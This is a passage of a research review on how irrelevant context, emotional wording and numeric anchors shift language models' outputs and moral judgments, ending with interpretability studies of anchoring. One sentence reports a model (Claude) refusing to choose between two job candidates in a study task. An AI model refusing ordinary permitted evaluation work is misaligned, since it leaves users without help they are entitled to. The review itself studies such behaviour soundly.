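In sentence completion, the effect grew with model size in base models but shrank with size in tuned ones. In sorting, it stayed about the same across base models but fell with size in tuned ones, so much that repetition made the largest tuned model worse at the task. Repetition also made tuned Mistral worse (−1.63).

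Ren and Wang conclude that base models process repeated words automatically and that tuned models reassess them in context. They add that further training may simply teach models to avoid repeating themselves. A person asked to complete four different sentences might also avoid giving the same answer every time.

The effect of repetition itself is probably smaller than the measured gains. The researchers cleared the context before each word's first appearance, so every later appearance came after more completed examples of the task. A model could improve just by learning from those examples what kind of answer the task requires, and base models have the most room to improve this way because they haven't been trained to follow requests.

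A smaller test with the base version of LLaMA 3 supports this concern. After the model had practiced on one set of words, the researchers swapped the labels and compared those words with new ones at the same stage. The gap between the right and wrong labels had been 0.98 before any practice. It was now 5.02 for practiced words and 4.02 even for new ones. Having seen a particular word before therefore added only 1.00, although the swapped labels may have reduced this advantage.

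When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers in the sorting history ("living" and "nonliving") with dots, the base models' average gain fell to 0.70, about 15 percent of its usual size. Most of the gain in that experiment therefore depended on having the previous answer in the prompt, which is closer to copying than to word priming.

People's results fell between those of the two kinds of model. In a matching experiment, 38 adults filled 11.2 percent of blanks with the target word with no earlier exposure and 41.7 percent after three exposures. The effect faded with distance, as in tuned models, but never reversed.

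Sentence structure can also carry over. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) tested how base models complete a sentence after a prime, such as a sentence about giving a toy to a man. The models used the "give something to someone" construction more often than without the prime. The completions that reused it also shared more words and meaning with the prime, though this doesn't show that one kind of repetition caused the other.

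### Irrelevant details in the answer

A related word can also change the content of an answer. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it answered "school bus driver". They call this semantic leakage, meaning that words in the prompt unduly influence the meaning of what follows. The literal meaning of an idiom can leak too. In one prompt, a woman "got cold feet" before speaking and stayed at home the next day because she had hurt part of her body. GPT-4 had to name the body part, and it chose her ankle.

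They wrote 109 prompts of this kind, each paired with a control prompt that left out the detail, and used automatic measures to score how similar each answer was to the detail. The Leak-Rate is the percentage of cases in which the answer to the full prompt is closer in meaning to the detail ("yellow") than the control answer is. Ties count as half, and 50 percent means no leakage. Across 13 models and three similarity measures, the rates ranged from 61.2 to 85.5 percent.

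Human raters also found leakage. Two annotators who didn't know the purpose of the study gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct an average leakage rate of 66.7 percent, somewhat below the automatic scores of 71.2 to 77.3 percent. Human ratings of GPT-4o in Chinese, Hebrew and mixtures of each with English ranged from 70.6 to 78.4 percent. Leakage also appeared in longer texts. For example, GPT-4o suggested blueberry pancakes when asked for a recipe to use with a blue pan.

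In the Llama families, instruction-tuned models leaked more than their base versions, and the difference was significant in four of five pairs. This is the reverse of the result for repeated words. Gonen and colleagues suggest that further training rewards specific answers over generic ones, and that using a detail from the prompt is an easy way to make an answer specific. A tuned model may therefore repeat a word less often but draw more on its associations.

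The Leak-Rate measures how often an answer moves closer to the detail, but not by how much, so a slight similarity counts the same as an obvious one like "school bus driver". It also compares the answer with one generated without the detail, rather than with what a sensible writer would have produced from the same prompt. If a story mentions that John likes dolphins, making his father a marine biologist is reasonable, because writers usually include details for a reason. It is hard to show that a detail's influence is "undue" when the prompt provides so little else to work with.

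A model can also have a low leakage rate because it ignores details in the prompt. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested four small Qwen 2.5 models and found that the smallest generally leaked least, but it often gave the same continuation whatever the prompt said. For example, it put a tree in the yard whether the house was black, green, brown or orange. The 3-billion-parameter model had the highest rate in most comparisons, largely because it repeated the colour it had just read.

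### Themes after an interruption

In these tests the detail usually comes just before the answer. *ImplicitMemBench*, released by Qin, Feng and colleagues in April 2026, tests whether a theme lasts through a change of subject. It has 100 priming items. The model reads either an evocative passage, such as one about an Arctic expedition, or a dry technical text, such as one about shipping-container standards. After two turns of neutral technical content, it gets a creative task, such as inventing a name or a slogan.

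GPT-4o-mini then compared the two answers and scored the theme's influence. The scoring guide capped the score at 20 for an answer that shared no wording with the passage, and at 40 for one that matched it in only one respect, such as setting or mood. The 17 models' average scores ranged from 42.67 (Llama-3.3-70B) to 51.95 (o4-mini-high). The guide classes 25 to 40 as moderate influence and 45 to 60 as strong, so the themes carried over.

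It is less clear whether a high score is desirable. The benchmark treats priming as a useful form of memory, but models with stronger priming also broke more of the task's formatting rules (correlation 0.63). Qin and colleagues report that five doctoral students achieved 100 percent on every part of the benchmark, but the scoring guide for priming stops at 95, so that result is difficult to interpret. The judge also looked for thematic differences between two creative answers, and could have found some by chance. Scoring pairs of answers that both followed technical texts would show how often this happens.

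### From words to preferences

These results don't show that priming changes what a model prefers. When GPT-4o completes "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves", it adds a detail about an imaginary man. An Arctic-themed slogan shows that some words became more probable, but not that the model would choose a colder holiday.

In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested preferences directly by giving five open-weight models 15 choices about housing, energy and working arrangements, each with two defensible options. Before each question, the models read a Reddit post supporting one option, a neutral passage on the same topic, a neutral passage on another topic, or nothing.

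Neutral passages had a modest effect. The largest was a 7.87 percentage point increase in the preference for remote work after a passage about work. Zheng and colleagues conclude that introducing a topic can itself change a preference, though this result is based on only five situations per topic. Posts expressing opinions had a much larger effect. Replacing a post with one that took the opposite side changed the probability of a choice by 55.54 points for housing, 39.93 for energy and 27.83 for work. But the posts gave personal reasons, so the models may have been responding to arguments and not just to a topic.

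Another of their experiments comes closer to showing that a mere mention can shift a choice. The models had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, after reading a review of features that weren't on the list, such as packaging. Praise for the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19.24 points, and criticism raised it by almost as much, 17.10 points. Reviews of the right product made little difference, but the models rarely chose wrongly without a review, so there was little room for improvement.

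*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) uses similar reasoning to separate priming from the effect of meaning. If a name alone influences a model, "You are not ChatGPT" should increase its preference for ChatGPT about as much as "You are ChatGPT" does. The product reviews fit this pattern, since criticism helped a product almost as much as praise.

Zheng and colleagues also had eight models make workplace decisions between a more cautious and a less cautious option. Without any added text, the models chose the less cautious option 43.4 percent of the time. Accounts of defects and delays lowered this rate by an average of 24.55 percentage points, and accounts of reliable performance raised it by 25.34. In GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, the rate fell from about 50 percent to less than 1 percent after the negative accounts. The researchers regard the accounts as irrelevant to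 the decisions, but a careful manager might double-check an order after reading about defects. The results may therefore reflect reasonable use of evidence as well as priming.

Passages about everyday activities made five models more likely to accept false claims about wind energy, by about 4 to 27 points depending on the claim. The passages had nothing to do with energy, so related meaning can't easily explain the shift. The baseline had no passage, so adding any text may have been enough to cause it.

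The order of words can also affect a choice, though not consistently. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, used the same adjectives for both job candidates in each of 200 pairs, but put the positive ones first for one and the negative ones first for the other. When both descriptions were in the same prompt, ChatGPT preferred the candidate with the positive words first, Gemini chose the two orders equally often and Claude refused to choose. When the models rated candidates separately, ChatGPT and Claude usually gave equal ratings, but any difference tended to favour the candidate with the negative words first. If positive first words simply made a model judge the rest of the description more favourably, they should have helped in both versions.

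Rewording a question can itself change a model's answer, so a test of priming has to keep the question identical and change only the text before it. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that rewording could strengthen or suppress models' preferences between names, cities and numbers. For example, when asked which of two cities they would "put first", models overwhelmingly chose the one that came first alphabetically.

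None of these experiments measures values such as honesty or privacy. To test privacy, one could ask a model to rate how much weight it should have in a policy. The question would follow a neutral passage about data storage, an unrelated passage of the same length, or no passage. If only the data storage passage changed the rating, the topic would be the likely cause.

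## Can irrelevant passages and loaded words change moral judgments?

Irrelevant emotional text can change a model's verdict on a moral case, and in small models the change can be large. Neutral text also changes verdicts, and in the most striking published result, it alone produced more than two-thirds of the effect.

### Unpleasant stories before a choice

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues tested 60 moral distractors, passages or images that set a mood without adding relevant facts to the case. The 30 passages came from a database of short personal stories that readers had rated from unpleasant to pleasant, and the 30 images came from a similar collection. Each set had ten negative, ten neutral and ten positive items. In one negative passage, a drunk man who smells of urine and old sweat grabs your sleeve outside a train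 station. A neutral passage describes brushing out an elaborate hairdo after a party, and a positive one describes a slow Saturday breakfast with the newspaper. The researchers left out extreme stories, such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from ordinary duties.

They put each passage before each case, with the word "Later" between them. They tested three small models (Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B) and GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model from 2025. The first set of cases came from MoralChoice, a collection of short scenarios with two possible actions. In 687 clear cases, one action is obviously better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. In 680 ambiguous cases, both actions break some moral rule, as when a relative asks for help to die.

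The measure is the probability of choosing the action that follows a given rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not deceive":

rule-following score = P(rule-following action) ÷ [P(rule-following action) + P(rule-breaking action)]

Suppose a model gives the rule-following option a probability of 0.6, the other option 0.2, and unrelated tokens the rest. The score is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75 percent. These are the average scores in the clear cases:

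| Model | No text | Positive passage | Neutral passage | Negative passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Llama-3.2-3B's score changed the most. It was almost 30 points lower after a negative passage than with no text, a 31 percent drop. But a neutral passage also lowered it by about 20 points, and a positive one by slightly more, so only about 9 points of the drop after the negative passage can reflect its tone.

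Negative passages lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 12.7 points compared with neutral text, the largest drop. Neutral and positive passages slightly raised this model's score, so the cause is probably the negative tone or something else the ten negative passages share. GPT-4.1's score fell by less than 1 point in the same comparison.

Llama's lower score may reflect confusion more than a change in moral preference. Shaw and colleagues ran every case with the two options in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that ignored the case and always chose option A would score 50 percent. The passages average 941 characters, while a MoralChoice case has one short sentence of context, so a 3-billion-parameter model could plausibly fail to take the case into account. If that happened, Llama would have chosen by option position more often after a passage than without one.

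A lower score could also be a prediction about people rather than a moral preference. The passages address the model as "you" and are followed by the question "Which of the following would you do?" A model could take this as a request to predict how a person would behave after being grabbed by a stranger, and a person in a bad mood may well be less helpful.

In the ambiguous cases, negative passages lowered the score by 1.0 to 5.5 points compared with neutral ones. These drops are less clearly a sign of worse behavior, because an action that follows one rule may break another. For example, refusing to help a relative die follows the rule against killing but may prolong their pain. Images had less effect than passages. The researchers tried images on only two models, Gemma-3-4B and an image-reading version of Qwen3-4B. Negative images lowered the score by at most 1.6 points compared with neutral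 ones.

Most of the differences between negative and neutral passages are highly significant, including the small ones in GPT-4.1. However, the statistical model treats the cases, but not the passages, as a sample from a larger population. The tests therefore show that these ten negative passages had a different effect from these ten neutral ones, but they are much weaker evidence about unpleasant text in general. Adding more passages would strengthen that evidence more than adding more cases.

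### Judging other people

Shaw and colleagues also asked the models to judge other people's behavior. The models rated 500 everyday actions from Norm Bank, a collection of common moral judgments, as good, acceptable or wrong. The tone of the passage had a clearer effect here. In Gemma-3-4B, the average probability of "wrong" was 35.0 percent after a neutral passage and 50.2 percent after a negative one. Adding a neutral passage had changed Gemma's figure by less than 2 points, so the extra text alone can't explain the shift. The probability rose from 16.9 to 33.1 percent in Qwen3-4B, but only from 79.3 to 83.3 percent in Llama-3.2-3B.

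GPT-4.1 didn't follow this pattern. Its probability of "wrong" was 29.0 percent with no passage, 32.2 percent after positive passages, 32.8 percent after negative ones and 35.5 percent after neutral ones. The study's main text describes GPT-4.1 as the only model without significant effects, but the detailed tests show that all three increases were significant. Since the probability rose after every type of passage, and most after neutral ones, this doesn't look like an effect of emotion.

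The last set of cases was 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The possible verdicts are that the poster, the other side, both or neither is at fault, or that more information is needed. The verdict that both were at fault was more likely after negative passages than after neutral ones, and the difference was significant in the three small models. Shaw and colleagues take this as a sign that the models became more disapproving.

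The other verdicts complicate that conclusion. Qwen3-4B gave the verdict against the poster alone a probability of 48.5 percent with no text, 22.1 percent after a neutral passage and 12.4 percent after a negative one. The combined probability of the two verdicts that blame the poster, alone or with others, was 25.7 percent after neutral passages and 18.7 percent after negative ones, so the negative passages made Qwen more lenient toward the poster. The same total fell in Llama and rose in Gemma. GPT-4.1 was the steadiest. None of its verdicts differed significantly from those it gave with no text, although "not the poster's fault" was 2.7 points less likely after a negative passage than after a neutral one.

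The models also had to explain their verdicts on these posts. A classifier that looked for moral themes such as harm, fairness and loyalty found almost the same mix in the explanations whichever passage the models were given, with typical changes of less than 2 percent. Someone reading the explanations would therefore have had little chance of noticing that an unrelated story had affected the verdict.

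### Feelings in a few words

A much shorter addition can have a large effect if it describes the person being judged. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 contested situations posted on the same Reddit forum, such as buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter. GPT-5.1 wrote two versions of each, one with a positive emotion ("Feeling joy, I am buying...") and one with a negative emotion ("Feeling remorse, I am buying..."). Seven models then rated each version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

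The first two columns of figures show the average change from the unmodified text, and the last shows the gap between the two emotional versions.

| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 2.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 1.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 0.49 |
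| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.05 |

The gap between the two emotional versions is more reliable than the change from the original wording. The rewriting often changed the grammar as well, turning a fragment such as "buying a purebred puppy" into a full sentence, and there was no version with a neutral opening. Both kinds of emotion raised the rating in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3-30B, so some of the change probably came from the rewriting. Comparing the two emotional versions largely cancels this out. A gap of 2.36 is more than a third of the scale's six-point range, whereas the gap in Gemini-3-Flash is almost zero.

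Whether the emotions are irrelevant is debatable. Most people think they can learn something about a person from their remorse, and in these ratings remorse made an action more acceptable even though it is an unpleasant feeling. Relief made actions less acceptable, possibly because a relieved narrator seems to have expected trouble. A model may therefore be drawing a reasonable inference about the narrator's attitude. But the question was how acceptable the situation is, and buying a puppy is the same act whether the narrator feels joy or remorse.

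A second test used sets of four claims that differ only in the reason given. For example, expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner is reasonable if it is the couple's anniversary and unreasonable if the speaker has just cheated on him. With the same emotion word added to all four claims, the models rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 3 to 20 percent of the sets, depending on the model and the emotion. Raising all four ratings equally couldn't reverse their order, so the emotion must have affected some claims more than others, unless the rewording itself changed the order.

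Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the pattern, but their human evidence is thin. Four people rated 100 situations, and their average rating rose by 0.20 with positive emotions and 0.25 with negative ones. The effect of negative emotions ranged from −0.26 in one person to +0.85 in another. The models also rated each version on its own, while each person rated all three and could have noticed that only the feeling had changed and ignored it.

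### The word "morally"

A prompt can also name the standard for a judgment without describing any emotion. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) had 14 models complete phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally", each paired with a matching phrase, in this case one that replaced "Comforting" with "Mocking". Each phrase also appeared without the final "morally". Other pairs concerned etiquette, prudence, taste or reasoning, and some described only good and bad things, such as harvests. Five people checked the pairs without knowing their intended categories, and 227 pairs passed.

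The researchers added up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "justified", and subtracted those of 14 disapproving ones, such as "wrong". They then calculated how far apart the better and worse phrases were, with 2 as the maximum. These are the medians for the 14 models:

| Kind of pair | With "morally" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conduct | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Other conduct (etiquette, prudence, taste, reasoning) | 0.69 | 0.68 |
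| Good and bad things | 0.37 | 0.64 |

The word "morally" widened the gap between the two phrases for moral conduct, hardly changed it for other conduct and narrowed it for things. This pattern is sensible, since it means little to ask whether a harvest is "morally" good. It doesn't show that the word makes models harsher or more lenient, because the gap would stay the same if both phrases became equally less acceptable.

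Few words other than verdicts fit naturally after "is morally", so a model gives verdict words more probability overall. This may explain part of the wider gap. If approving words have a probability of 0.3 and disapproving words 0.1, the score is 0.2. Doubling both raises the score to 0.4, although the model still favors approval by three to one.

Most of the phrases followed two fixed sentences unrelated to children or playgrounds, one describing a sunny beach day as good and the other a flat tire as bad. In Llama-3.2-1B, these sentences raised the share of probability on evaluative words from 2–16 percent to 31–63 percent in prompts without "morally". Without them, when the prompt was only the phrase and "is", the 14 models gave the answer words just 2 to 3 percent of the probability but still favored the better phrase in 94 to 97 percent of pairs. The two sentences therefore affected how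 likely the models were to give an evaluative answer much more than which phrase they preferred, which fits the weak effects of neutral topics on choices about housing or work.

### Context that may deserve weight

Moral judgments should sometimes change with the circumstances. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, rewrote ambiguous MoralChoice cases to add considerations that many people would take into account. In one case, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. A rewritten case can state the benefit of breaking the rule ("to prevent greater loss of life"), describe suffering vividly ("terrified screams") or replace strangers with the reader's family.

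The team tested 22 models on 302 cases, asking each question 60 times with different wordings and answer orders. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, most of them by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, spelling out the consequences had the largest effect, followed by emotional description and then relationships. Models that followed the rules strictly in the original cases shifted about as much as the others.

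Most of these shifts are larger than the 1.0 to 5.5 point differences between negative and neutral passages in the distractor study's ambiguous cases. Both studies used cases from the same collection, so this suggests that models respond more to considerations within a case than to an unrelated story before it. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and scoring.

People's preferences shifted about as much as the models' did. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the cases, family ties raised the preference for breaking the rule by 12.2 points, vivid suffering by 10.5 and explicit consequences by 8.3. The models' average shifts were in the reverse order. Agreement with people on the original cases didn't guarantee similar shifts. Conversely, OpenHermes-2.5, an open model built on Mistral-7B, agreed with the survey in only 35 percent of the original cases, but its responses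 to emotional descriptions followed people's fairly closely (rank correlation 0.61).

Whether the shifts are justified depends on the kind of change and on one's moral theory. Replacing strangers with family changes a fact, which should change the verdict if people have special duties to relatives, but is favoritism if everyone's life counts equally. The other two changes mostly emphasize what the original already implied, because the rewrites were supposed to keep the outcomes the same. People evidently give these changes weight, though a careful judge might not. All three changes were designed to favor breaking the rule, so the shifts can't show whether models respond equally to reasons for keeping it.

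*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the conflict the same but varies the narration and the method of requesting a verdict. Four models were fairly robust to superficial noise but highly sensitive to the story's point of view. In many cases, the method of requesting a verdict also determined whether the model blamed or cleared the narrator. This is one reason not to pool the distractor results, since some come from questions about what "you" would do and others from verdicts on other people.

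### Dice and prison sentences

There appear to be no experiments that put an arbitrary number before a moral rating or a request for a donation. The closest test is a 2006 experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, in which experienced legal professionals gave longer sentences after a higher roll of the dice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on human and automated decisions in court, lists anchoring among the biases that experiments have found in jurors and professional judges.

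In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) adapted the dice experiment for Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The prompt stated the sum of two dice and then described a shoplifting case, with possible sentences from 3 to 9 months. They collected 500 responses for each sum from 2 to 12 and calculated the average sentence, weighted by probability.

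Jev's average was 6.25 months when the dice showed 3 and 6.55 months when they showed 9. Legal professionals had given averages of 5.28 and 7.81 months after the same two numbers. The anchoring index is therefore 0.05 for Jev and 0.42 for the professionals. Over the full range, Jev's average rose from 6.34 months at 2 to 6.81 at 12, which also gives an index of about 0.05.

The effect is small but statistically clear. The average sentence fell as the sum of the dice rose from 2 to 4, and generally increased only from 5 onward. Jev's own measure of its confidence in each sentence, which runs from 0 to 100 percent, never exceeded 17.6 percent and was 0.8 percent when the dice showed 12. The experiment had no condition without dice, and all 5,500 responses concern a single case.

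The human and model experiments also used different kinds of anchor. The legal professionals first considered whether the right sentence was higher or lower than the number, whereas Jev only read it. Incidental numbers have weak or no effects on people, so Jev's low index doesn't show that it would resist a number it was asked to compare with its answer. The result is also weak evidence about chat models, which work differently. A better test would use many cases, ask for the comparison in some prompts and not in others, and include prompts with no number.

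Sympathetic details about a defendant can sway judges without swaying a model. *Judge AI* (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy, as law students had done, and prompts that encouraged it to decide more like a human judge didn't change this. The study tested only one model on one case.

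### Smells, noise and disgust in people

Shaw and colleagues took the idea for their distractors from situationism, the view that passing circumstances explain moral behavior better than stable character does. Its supporters cite a 1975 experiment in which lawnmower noise made people less helpful, and a 1997 experiment in which people in shopping malls were more helpful near pleasant smells, such as cinnamon rolls. Both experiments measured helping behavior rather than moral judgment.

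The evidence on disgust is more closely related to moral judgment but no more settled. In a 2014 experiment, a disgusting smell lowered support for gay marriage. The distractor paper also cites studies from 2011 and 2018 that link political attitudes to how sensitive a person is to disgust. That link can exist even if a bad smell never changes anyone's opinion, so the 2011 study is a weak match for the Norm Bank results that the paper compares it with.

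Critics of situationism question whether the experiments are valid, or argue that a stable character can include different responses to different situations. The distractor study does not argue for or against situationism. The claim that a passing cue can change moral behavior resembles the bolder claims of social priming, such as the one based on the graph-paper experiment, which failed to replicate, so a few striking results are not enough to establish it.

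The human experiments therefore can't confirm that the models are showing a human bias. They also used real smells and noise, while the models read descriptions. For a direct comparison, researchers would give people the same stories about the train station, the hairdo and the breakfast, and then the same moral cases, with each person seeing only one version of each case.

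## What happens inside the model when an anchor works?

A number in a prompt could shift an answer toward itself in at least three ways. The model may copy the number, because text that has already appeared tends to be more likely to appear again. It may treat the number as evidence about the answer. Or the number may activate related values and facts, as Strack and Mussweiler proposed for people.

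All three would shift the answer in the same direction, so experiments that only compare answers can't easily separate them. Studies of the model's internal workings have so far been better at locating the effect than at explaining it.

### Three methods

The models in these studies process text in a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's activation, the list of numbers that represents the token at that point. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks then transform the information at each token separately. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

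Shapley values, from game theory, divide a payoff among the players who produced it. Here the players are parts of the prompt and the payoff is the log-probability of an answer. Researchers remove the parts in every combination and measure how much the log-probability changes when they add the anchor back. The average change is the anchor's contribution. The method measures how much each part affects the answer's log-probability, but not how the model processes it.

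In activation patching, researchers run a model on two versions of a prompt and copy an activation from one run into the other. If the copied activation changes the answer, it carried information that the answer depends on.

Circuit localization extends this idea to the whole network. Researchers estimate how much each component or connection contributes to an effect, keep the highest-ranked ones as the "circuit", and check how much of the effect that circuit reproduces.

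### When behavior and attribution disagree

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured the anchor's contribution in six open models with up to 7 billion parameters. The prompts imitated the wheel-of-fortune experiment. In one, a spinner had stopped at 10. The model was asked whether the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than 10, and then asked to guess the percentage. The study used five such questions, each with two pairs of anchors 55 points apart. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and took the weighted average, rather than having the models write answers.

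Each prompt had four parts: the scene, the comparison, the final question and the number. Each part can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, few enough to test them all. Valencia-Clavijo describes the results as Shapley values, but the formula and the results table use a related measure, the Banzhaf value. It gives equal weight to all eight combinations of the other three parts, whereas a Shapley value gives extra weight to the cases where all or none of them are present.

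The averages below cover the ten pairings of questions and anchors. They leave out the original question about African countries, which the models may have seen in training. The change in contribution is the high anchor's average contribution minus the low anchor's. The last column shows each model's rank on a combined score of behavior and attribution.

| Model | Rise in average answer (points) | Anchoring index | Change in contribution | Combined score |
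|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 24.3 | 0.44 | +1.2 | top three |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.4 | 0.41 | +0.3 | top three |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 21.4 | 0.39 | 0.0 | bottom three |
| GPT-2 | 10.6 | 0.19 | +0.1 | bottom three |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 7.4 | 0.13 | −0.2 | bottom three |
| Phi-2 | 5.6 | 0.10 | +0.6 | top three |

The higher anchor raised the average answer in 58 of the 60 cases, but its attributed contribution was often smaller than the low anchor's. GPT-Neo's and Falcon's answers each rose in all ten cases, although the high anchor contributed less than the low one in eight of GPT-Neo's cases and four of Falcon's. Phi-2 had the smallest shifts but the second-largest increase in contribution.

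The likely reason is that the attribution score averages the anchor's contribution over all 101 possible answers, so it doesn't show which way the anchor moved the answer. Suppose only 10, 40 and 65 percent were possible, and the anchors 10 and 65 each added 2 to the log-probability of their own value and nothing to the others. Both would have an average contribution of 0.67, even though they pulled the answer in opposite directions. A higher score for 65 may only mean that it makes the model more likely than 10 does to answer with a percentage of any size.

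The study's significance tests for behavior have the same problem, since they compare the average log-probability of all 101 answers. A 1.5-point rise in Phi-2 therefore counts as highly significant, while a 53-point rise in Llama-2 does not. The combined score also gives attribution a lot of weight. Before adjusting for significance, it counts a 20-point shift as 0.2 and a 0.6 change in contribution as about 0.54. As a result, Phi-2 scored as more anchored than Falcon, even though Falcon's answers moved almost four times as far.

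Looking at the contributions for each answer would be more informative. If an anchor of 65 raised only the probability of "65%", that would suggest copying, whereas a rise in the probability of every answer from 60 to 70 would fit the activation of related values. Some of Llama-2's answers look like copying. With anchors of 30 and 85, its average estimates of the share of EU members in the UN were 30.9 and 84.2. Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about the internal mechanism.

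### An effect in the early layers

Huang and colleagues applied activation patching to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They picked ten SynAnchors questions that had already shown anchoring, six with comparison anchors and four with incidental numbers. They ran each prompt normally and saved the activations, then added random noise to selected tokens, including the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. Finally, they kept the noise but restored one saved activation at a time.

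They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, to measure how far each output was from the original. If restoring an activation reduces the divergence from 0.8 with the noise to 0.3, that activation scores 0.5. A high score means that the answer depends heavily on that activation.

The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle of the model's 32 layers. Even there, they didn't clearly matter more than the subject of the question. The model's own answer to the comparison, "higher" or "lower", barely influenced its estimate. Incidental numbers had some effect, but less than the subject, and rarely in the later layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly while the model combines neighboring tokens into meaningful units.

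They compare this to a shallow form of selective accessibility. The comparison is loose, because the patching results show no sign of a search for facts consistent with the anchor.

The results also don't show that the effect ends in the early layers. Attention heads can move information from the anchor to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. After that, restoring the activation at the anchor's position makes little difference, even if later layers are still using the number.

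The scores also measure any change in the output, not just movement toward the anchor, so a token could score highly because it indicates what kind of number to give. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different measures and ways of corrupting the prompt led to different conclusions with this method. The finding is best treated as provisional because it comes from ten questions and one model.

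### Following the connections

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced anchoring through whole networks of connections in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They turned 100 questions from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct answer and both anchors. For one question, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49.

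In the sentence before the question, a slot machine stopped on one of the anchors. The control prompt kept this sentence but replaced the anchor with Xs that took up the same number of tokens. This avoids the problem with the bare-question control in Owusu and Feldman's earlier study.

To trace the effect, they needed a single number that changes when anchoring occurs. They chose the logit difference between two answer letters:

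logit difference = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor's option

Suppose the letter for 27 days, the correct answer, has a logit of 8 and the letter for 49 days has a logit of 5. The difference of 3 makes the correct option about 20 times as probable as the other. If a slot machine showing 49 reduces the difference to 1, the correct option is only 2.7 times as probable, though the model would still choose it.

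The logit difference fell on average in all four models, with both high and low anchors. The smallest fall was 0.12, in base Llama with low anchors, and the largest was 7.10, in tuned Qwen with high anchors. The average answer also moved toward the anchor in every case, by 2 to 20 percent of the range between the lowest and highest options.

The two measures don't always agree, because the logit difference ignores seven of the nine options. For high anchors, the correlation between them was 0.73 in base Qwen and 0.75 in base Llama, but only 0.18 in tuned Llama. A circuit for the logit difference in tuned Llama may therefore explain little of the shift in the model's average answer.

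### Connections and single components

Owusu and colleagues ranked components and connections with attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch mathematically instead of running the model again for every one. To test a circuit, they gave the model the control prompt and kept only the circuit's activations, replacing all others with those from the anchored prompt. They then calculated how much of the gap between the two prompts the circuit recovered:

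share recovered = (difference with the circuit − difference in the anchored run) ÷ (difference in the control run − difference in the anchored run)

If the logit difference is 3 in the control run, 1 in the anchored run and 2.8 with the circuit, the circuit has recovered 90 percent of the gap. The score averages this percentage over the full range of circuit sizes, so a high score means that a small circuit is enough to recover most of the gap.

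With the more accurate of two ranking methods, circuits made of connections scored 0.92 to 0.97 and circuits made of whole components scored 0.60 to 0.71. Randomly chosen connections scored about 0.25 to 0.33.

Connections do better because they allow a finer selection. An attention head sends its output to many later components, and perhaps only a few of those connections affect the answer. A circuit of connections can include one useful connection from each of many heads, while a circuit of components of similar size has to include every connection from a few heads. The result is evidence against a single "anchoring head", but it doesn't show that anchoring is unusually spread out, because connections also recover other behaviors better than components do.

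The highest-ranked 5 percent of connections ran mostly between attention heads, as most connections in these models do. But connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks were heavily overrepresented. In base Qwen, they made up about 30 percent of the circuits but under 5 percent of all connections. Feed-forward blocks therefore seem to take part in the effect, though their role is unknown.

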